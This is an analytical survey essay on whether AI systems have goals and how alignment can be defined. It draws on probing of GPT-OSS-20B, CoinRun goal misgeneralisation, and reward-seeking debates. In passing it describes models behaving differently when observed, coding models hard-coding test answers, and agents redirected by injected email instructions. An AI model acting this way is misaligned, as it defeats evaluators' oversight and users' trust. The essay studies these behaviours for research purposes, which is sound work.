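Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system avoids these difficulties. Different networks, or even different parts of one network, can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. A mouse may also reach the cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese at all. They cite a 2024 study of real mice in which brain cells tracked an animal's progress through a task, which suggests that the animal could reach its goal without representing it explicitly.

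They also ran their own experiment, training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which shows how hard it is to read a task from raw parameters. Most researchers looking for goals record a network's activity while it works instead, as in the Othello experiments, and that activity may be easier to interpret.

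*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal and colleagues, combined such recordings with tests of behaviour. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, as it moved one step at a time through grids towards a goal square. The grids were between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes. They showed the model the whole grid as text, because when part of it was hidden, models tended to wander back and forth, even the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking. That would have made it hard to tell whether a model lacked the ability to reach the square or lacked the goal of reaching it.

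The model made more mistakes in larger and more crowded grids. But rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so its success did not depend on a habit such as favouring one direction.

Arghal and colleagues then added keys:

- When a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key, it fetched the key and reached the goal in 100% of runs.
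- When there was no door and the key was useless, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of the moves that were not optimal, 75% went towards the key.
- When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress from text about games, and that this association sometimes competed with the instructions. The 75% figure describes few moves, since about 97% of all moves were optimal, and some mistakes would head towards the key by chance. The two-path grids are better evidence that the key attracted the model, because a model that ignored it should have taken each path about half the time. This attraction doesn't establish that collecting keys was a goal. To test that, someone would have to see what the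 model did when getting a key took more effort.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on its internal activity just before and just after it reasoned about a move. The probes classified each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Before reasoning, the best probes were right for about 70–75% of squares. A linear probe was right for only 39% on the 11 × 11 grids, so the information was present but not in a simple form. The decoded maps often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the best guess from each map was on average less than two squares from the true position, even in the largest grids. Map accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it.

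Other probes tried to decode the model's next ten moves all at once. The best of them did as follows:

| what the probe had to predict | before reasoning | after reasoning | chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| the next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | lower | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the next move easier to decode but the map harder. The probes predicted all the moves together, so they couldn't use their earlier guesses to work out later moves. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which suggests that the probes weren't simply solving the maze themselves. But even before reasoning, the probe got the first five moves right only about one time in fourteen, so any plan the model had was weakly represented or hard to decode.

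The decoded maps offer another way to tell whether the model made a mistake because it had the wrong information or because it wasn't pursuing the goal. If its map places the goal two squares left of the true position, a move to the left may be a mistake on the true grid but sensible on the map. Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the model's mistakes were optimal moves on the decoded map.

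This is suggestive, but two facts weaken it. First, even a badly wrong map would make some mistakes look sensible, since more than one direction is often optimal on an open grid. Second, on average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the true grid. If the model were acting on the decoded map, we would expect the reverse. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to picking a single square each for the agent and the goal when the decoded map was blurred. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps did better than the true grid, but allowing more squares also gives any move more chances to count as optimal.

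### Whether inner evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that findings about a model's internals cannot establish what it believes, wants or intends unless researchers also study how it behaves in many settings. They criticize a common procedure in which researchers list the features of a mental state, find something inside the model that has those features, and conclude that the model has the mental state.

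They think this procedure can't rule out close alternatives. For example, a lawyer may act throughout a trial on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it, an attitude philosophers call **acceptance**. A probe that found "the client is innocent" marked as true inside a model would not show whether the model believed it or accepted it. The difference appears when the stakes change. The lawyer would not lend her client her savings, but someone who believed he was innocent might.

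Desires raise a similar problem, because much of what we mean by wanting something concerns what a person would do to get it. Intentions raise it too. In one study, a language model writing a rhyming couplet had apparently settled on "hat" as the last word, but "cat" continued to influence the line. I. Williams took this as evidence against a real commitment, since an intention is supposed to settle what one will do. Friedman and Duede answer that people often keep a second plan in reserve and choose a first plan that leaves room for it. To find out which description is right, someone would have to make "hat" impossible and see what the model did, because looking at the two words inside the model won't settle it.

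They support the argument with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produces much narrower signals. When they applied those, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

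The argument is convincing within its limits, but behavioural evidence needs to be combined with evidence about a system's inner workings, since a system may behave well only because that serves an unwelcome goal. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model might act differently when it detects an observer. Observing such a model more could simply produce more good behaviour. They claim only that research on models' inner workings is not the largest part of the answer. MacDermott and colleagues, whose own measure is behavioural, think that understanding the algorithm a network has learned might reveal which outcomes it is directed at, in a way that still holds when conditions change. They also propose applying their measure to a network's hidden states, by asking how well its actions fit goals defined over those states.

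The most direct way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to change what a network represents and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If some state inside GPT-OSS-20B represents the goal's position, altering that state should send the model to a different square. Arghal and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, replacing some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either where the model had read the grid or just before it gave its answer. Replacing everything the model has computed from the grid is much like showing it another grid, so the experiment did not isolate a state that represents the goal and steers the model towards it.

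## What a system must have before alignment can be defined for it

Nobody has yet found a state inside GPT-OSS-20B that represents the goal square and steers the model towards it. This may not matter to someone who only wants the model to go where people send it. But if alignment is a match between a system's goals and what somebody wants, a system without goals is neither aligned nor misaligned.

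The conclusion depends on whether alignment is a match of that kind. The definitions in use sound alike but differ on this point.

### Trying, sharing a goal and behaving well

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined **intent alignment** as an AI trying to do what people want it to do. He had earlier compared such an AI to a human assistant who tries hard to do what her employer wants. She may misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect and still be aligned, because the definition concerns her motives, not her knowledge or skill. For example, if she buys apples because she thinks her employer likes them, she is aligned even if he would have preferred oranges.

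Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, starts from similar words but defines a system as aligned if its goals conform to what its designers want. Dung argues that good behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A simple chess program that loses even to mediocre opponents still has the goal its designer wants, which is to win, so it is weak but not misaligned. And a person may do what someone else wants only because of a threat, without sharing their goal.

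Coercion also separates Dung's definition from Christiano's. A cashier who empties the till at gunpoint is trying to do what the robber wants, so she is aligned with him by Christiano's wording but not by Dung's. She doesn't share the robber's goal and will stop helping once he puts the gun down. An AI system that helped people only because they could switch it off would likewise meet Christiano's definition but not Dung's. Sharing a goal also means wanting the same outcome. Two friends who each think "I want the last piece of cake" don't share a goal, because each wants a different person to get it.

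In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) ask how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. They count any policy that produces such behaviour as a solution. Taken literally, this requires only that the system behave as the user intends.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system could align with. Suppose a man tells a shopping assistant to get him something salty. The six would lead to different orders:

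| the assistant does what | it might order |
|---|---|
| he instructs it to do | a bag of salt |
| he intends it to do | crisps |
| his behaviour reveals he prefers | crisps and beer, which he buys every Friday |
| he would want if he were rational and informed | another brand of crisps, because the maker has recalled his usual one |
| is objectively best for him | fruit, because of his blood pressure |
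| it morally ought to do, as he or society defines it | crisps at full price, although a false complaint would get him a free bag |

Gabriel prefers moral principles, the last of these, partly because they can combine a person's instructions with limits on what the system may do. But every item on the list describes what the system does, and none requires it to have a goal.

### The person's intentions and the system's

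In Gabriel's list and in Leike and colleagues' definition, "alignment with intentions" means alignment with the person's intentions, not the system's. A lift that stops at the floor a passenger chose acts in accordance with her intention without having any intentions of its own.

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers and finds that researchers often use "intentions", "preferences", "instructions" and "values" interchangeably. It adopts Gabriel's list to distinguish them. The list helps specify what in a person a system is meant to match, but it leaves open what the system must have to match any of them.

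Leike and colleagues propose using the user's feedback to train a model of what the user wants, and then using that model's scores as the reward for an agent. They write that people who understand the reward function know whether the agent's "intentions are aligned with the user's intentions". This is a much stronger claim than their definition of alignment makes, because it implies that the agent also has intentions and that people can learn the agent's intentions by studying the reward.

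### Systems with no goals

A recording that warns railway passengers to mind the gap does what the station's staff want, but it isn't trying to do anything. Christiano called a system misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want, which, taken literally, makes the recording misaligned. He almost certainly didn't mean this, since he was discussing AI that people build to help them, and his example of misalignment was an AI that wants paperclips while people want to flourish.

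Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, reach the opposite verdict. They measure misalignment as the chance that two agents picked at random from a group have conflicting goals on some matter. In the simplest version of their model, each agent has at most one goal, any two different goals conflict, and having no goal conflicts with nothing. If four residents of a street want a park and four want a car park, misalignment is

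2 × 4 × 4 / 8² = 0.5.

If we add eight parking meters, which have no goals, it falls to

2 × 4 × 4 / 16² = 0.125.

Alignment is 1 minus misalignment, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.875 even though no resident has changed her mind. The formula also gives perfect alignment for a group made up of one resident and an object that has no goals, such as a parking meter.

It seems better to say that the recording and the meter are neither aligned nor misaligned. People call a system misaligned to warn that it may work against them, and aligned to suggest that it will go on helping when circumstances change. The recording gives no reason to expect either. Kierans and colleagues' model is also useful because it treats goals one subject at a time. A chess program may have the goal of winning and no goal about immigration, so its designer could sensibly ask whether it is aligned about chess but not whether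 it is aligned about immigration.

### The training objective as a substitute

Someone could reply that this excludes only recordings and parking meters, because developers train every learning system on some objective, and that objective is its goal. LaCroix (2026) holds in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI agent has no inherent values and that its "values" are the objective functions people program into it. Dung similarly holds that the reward function determines a reinforcement learning agent's goals. If they are right, anyone can find out a system's goals by reading its training code.

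Alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents do not, in general, try to get reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts litter in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to the action. Training then strengthens the robot's tendency to notice litter, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot may later discover what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would only strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and a robot that is trying to put litter in bins has no reason to want that.

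Turner argued that training need not produce systems that want reward, even though it keeps whatever earns the most reward, because it also keeps whatever goes along with reward. If the bin is the only red thing in the room, training favours robots that head for red things just as strongly. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but most people care more about food or love than about having as many children as possible.

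Turner's argument shows that reward isn't by definition an agent's goal. Whether trained agents will still come to pursue reward is a question for experiment. Turner described a test that would help answer it, in which an agent can either take the reward without finishing the task or finish the task without the reward. The agent's choice would be evidence of which one it pursues.

A contributor to the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* objects that Turner's claim can fail even for the training methods he had in mind, because of meta-learning. In meta-learning, training on many tasks gives a network a procedure for learning new ones. For example, a network that has played thousands of sets of slot machines, and can see each payout, might learn to adapt its behaviour to get reward from a new set, by trying every machine and then keeping to the one that pays best.

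Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely in language models than he first supposed, because their training text discusses reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it without some additional pressure towards it. Cheating doesn't show whether a model seeks reward either, because a coding model that writes the expected answers into its program to pass a test might be aiming for the reward, the passed test or the user's approval.

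In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew a related distinction between the objective that designers use to train a system and the objective the trained system pursues. They focused on systems that learn to search among possible actions for those that best serve some objective, and called these systems mesa-optimisers. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system can pursue the wrong goal without searching in this way, and its experiments do not depend on the system doing so.

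### The runner and the coin

Langosco and colleagues ran the CoinRun experiments that Ward and colleagues later used to test for intention. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, so the training objective was exactly what the experimenters wanted. During training, the coin was always by the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still ran past enemies and obstacles to that wall.

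They call this **goal misgeneralisation**. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. A badly chosen reward is a different problem, which Gabriel illustrates with an agent in the racing game CoastRunners that learned to go round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. That agent earned a high score because the score was a poor description of what its designers wanted. In CoinRun the score was right, and the agent earned a low one because it pursued something else.

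It also differs from simple incompetence, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the difference matters in practice. A system may plan by predicting the results of its actions and estimating how good those results are. If it fails in new situations because it predicts badly, better predictions will help, but if its estimate of what is good is wrong, they may only help it reach the wrong result more reliably.

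Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at going to it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which gave the phenomenon its name, repeated the experiment and varied the coin's position within the last 20% of the level. An agent trained this way could find coins anywhere. So this failure is easy to prevent if someone notices that the coin is always at the end of the level.

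Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but this is weak evidence that it was going for the coin. The coin was often in the way, so a program that only chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it 55.50% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues attribute most or all of the 3.63-point difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

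Their remedy was an algorithm that compared pictures from 50 of the new levels with what had earned reward in training. It produced two guesses about the reward, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a picture typical of each and chose the coin, and further training on that guess raised the success rate to 71.70%. An agent that pursued both guesses equally, without human help, reached 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues developed the algorithm at a company that owns it, and even the better agent missed more than a quarter of the coins. But the experiment shows how little information was missing, since one choice between two pictures was enough to identify the intended goal.

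Langosco and colleagues also studied what the original agent pursued instead of the coin its trainers had rewarded. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. Across 950 pictures, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. The experimenters then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed these estimates would have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

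In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not distinguished between reaching a line and reaching something yellow, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the trainers intended.

Another agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys it already had, displayed in a corner of the screen.

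A sceptic might deny that any of these agents has a goal, since running right and jumping over obstacles could be a complicated reflex. Langosco and colleagues claim only that the agent behaves as if it were optimising a different reward. In a simpler grid environment, they used the method of *Agents and Devices* to estimate the probability that a policy was an agent. The estimate was 0.9999 for a policy that headed for its target's old location, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single path and got stuck elsewhere. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger environments. But even if the CoinRun agent has no goal, that doesn't make the training objective a better substitute for one.

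These findings are evidence against identifying the agent's values with the objective function its developers wrote. They don't refute LaCroix's account as a whole, because LaCroix also counts a lack of information about how a system will behave in new conditions as a source of misalignment, and that fits CoinRun well enough.

### Five conditions

If nobody can determine a system's goal from its training objective, what must the system itself be like before someone can call it aligned?

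A system needs a boundary before alignment can be defined for it. Suppose a company runs a chatbot behind a filter that deletes insults before customers see them. The model and filter together behave as the company wants, but the model alone does not. Even someone who cares only about behaviour has to say whether she is judging the model alone or the model with its filter. The machinery does not determine that choice, as Abel and colleagues argued about agency in general.

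To be trying to do something, a system must also be sensitive to the consequences of its actions. If engineers filled the gap at the station, the recording would go on warning passengers about it. A system that was trying to keep passengers safe would stop once it found out, and warn them about something else.

A system's goal must be determinate enough to compare with what a person wants. A cleaning robot's goal might be a clean floor or a floor that looks clean to its camera. The owner cares about the difference because a robot with the second goal could push dirt under the rug. Some differences between goals don't matter to the person. Someone who wants a mouse out of the larder doesn't need to know whether the mouse wants cheese or just wants to stop being hungry.

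The person's wishes may be indeterminate too. Someone who asks an assistant to book a hotel room may have no wish about which floor it is on. Gabriel notes Bratman's point that intentions usually belong to partial plans, which people fill in as they go. A system cannot match or violate a wish that the person has not yet formed.

How stable a system's goal must be for the system to count as aligned depends on how it will be used. Calling it aligned at one moment requires little stability, since it could be aligned on Monday and misaligned on Tuesday. A company that plans to let a system run by itself for a week needs the goal to stay the same throughout the week and across the kinds of prompts the system will receive. Varying success does not necessarily mean that the goal is changing, because high error-incoherence can come from pursuing one goal unreliably.

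Intent alignment also requires the capacity to represent what a person wants. A system that always buys apples for a man who likes them has a goal that matches his. A system trying to do what he wants would switch to oranges if it learned that he now preferred them, so it needs some way to keep track of his wishes. Christiano accepted that it may not be meaningful to call an assistant aligned with someone it cannot recognise or communicate with. Gabriel thinks that to grasp the intention behind an instruction, an AI may need a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. This capacity is not enough for alignment, since a con man can also know what his victim wants.

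The definitions need different combinations of these conditions:

| condition | trying to do what a person wants | sharing the designers' goal | behaving as the user intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| boundary | yes | yes | yes |
| sensitivity to consequences | yes | yes | no |
| determinate goal | yes | yes | no |
| stability | for a lasting verdict | for a lasting verdict | only of behaviour |
| representing what a person wants | yes | no | no, though many tasks need it |

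Four kinds of system meet them to different degrees:

| system | boundary | sensitivity to consequences | determinate goal | stability | represents what a person wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thermostat | clear | only to the temperature | yes, the setting on the dial | yes | no |
| text predictor trained only on finished text | fairly clear | no | only those of characters in the text | changes with the text | probably |
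| CoinRun agent | actor alone, or actor and critic | within the game | enough to rule out the coin | yes | no |
| language-model agent | several candidates | often | usually, for the task in hand | doubtful across prompts | probably |

Whether a thermostat can be aligned depends on what counts as a goal. Dung uses a deliberately minimal notion, close to Dennett's. By that standard, a thermostat could have the goal of keeping a room at 20°C, and it would be aligned with an owner who wants the same. But if she feels too hot and doesn't touch the dial, nothing in the thermostat represents that she would like it cooler, so intent alignment doesn't apply.

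To continue a story about a disappointed customer, a text predictor may have to represent what the customer wanted, but it isn't trying to give him anything. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would be designed to represent goals in this way without pursuing them. Under definitions of alignment that require goals, such a system is neither aligned nor misaligned, however capable it is. Dung would disagree about the text predictor, on the grounds that people can predict a complex language model better if they attribute to it the goal of completing text accurately. But that goal seems to add little to the prediction that the model will continue the text accurately.

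If the CoinRun agent has a goal, it is misaligned by Dung's definition, since reaching the right end of the level is not what its designers wanted. It can't be intent-aligned, because nothing in it represents a person or what a person wants. By the behavioural definition, it was aligned on the levels it trained on and misaligned on the others.

Intent alignment fits language-model agents best. When an agent repairing a program reads an error message and changes its approach, we can reasonably ask whether it is trying to do what the user wants. But the answer may apply only to that agent on that task. It need not hold for the same model with other tools, or after a stranger's email has changed its instructions.

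### Judging conduct instead

A different response is to drop the requirement that a system have goals. A pharmacist who refuses to double a prescription at a patient's request meets the standards of her job, whatever her motives. In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that an AI system should likewise meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. People can check whether an assistant keeps secrets or admits mistakes without settling whether it has goals.

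The approach also suits the way developers report on their models. With a new model, they often publish a system card describing how it behaved in tests. They can report how often the model went beyond its instructions, and call that conduct misaligned, without settling whether the model has goals. A customer can use that figure either way when deciding whether to give the model access to her files.

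Matching goals would not guarantee good conduct. LaCroix borrows a point from economics, that two parties with identical incentives can still end up at odds if one lacks information the other has. A builder may want the same house his client wants and still put in stairs, because nobody told him that she uses a wheelchair. Christiano would call the builder aligned but ignorant, though the client may reasonably want a separate term for whether she got the right house.

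Judging a system by its conduct alone, though, puts Dung's weak chess program in the same category as a strong one that is trying to lose, and the two need different remedies. More practice would probably help the weak program, but it might make the strong one better at losing.

Critics also object that behavioural definitions reveal little about untested situations. An observer who had watched the CoinRun agent on a million ordinary levels would have seen it collect the coins and had good reason to call it aligned. Strictly, the weakness is in the evidence, not the definition. Leike and colleagues define alignment for a policy, which covers every situation the system could meet, tested or not, but the observer has seen only some of them.

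Defenders of behavioural definitions can answer that claims about goals face the same limit. The same observer would have wrongly said that the agent's goal was to get the coin. Even after the experimenters moved the coin, "go right" and "go to the wall" both fitted the agent's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues' result about the medical AI is a more general reason for caution, since past behaviour may not determine what an agent will do in new conditions even when its goal is known.

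Thinking about goals can still help people choose which situations to test. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall because their two hypotheses about its goal predicted different behavior there. Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm searches for such differences automatically, by identifying which other outcomes accompanied reward in training. Someone who judges only conduct can run the same tests, but wouldn't get the idea of making a hole in the wall from a long record of collected coins.
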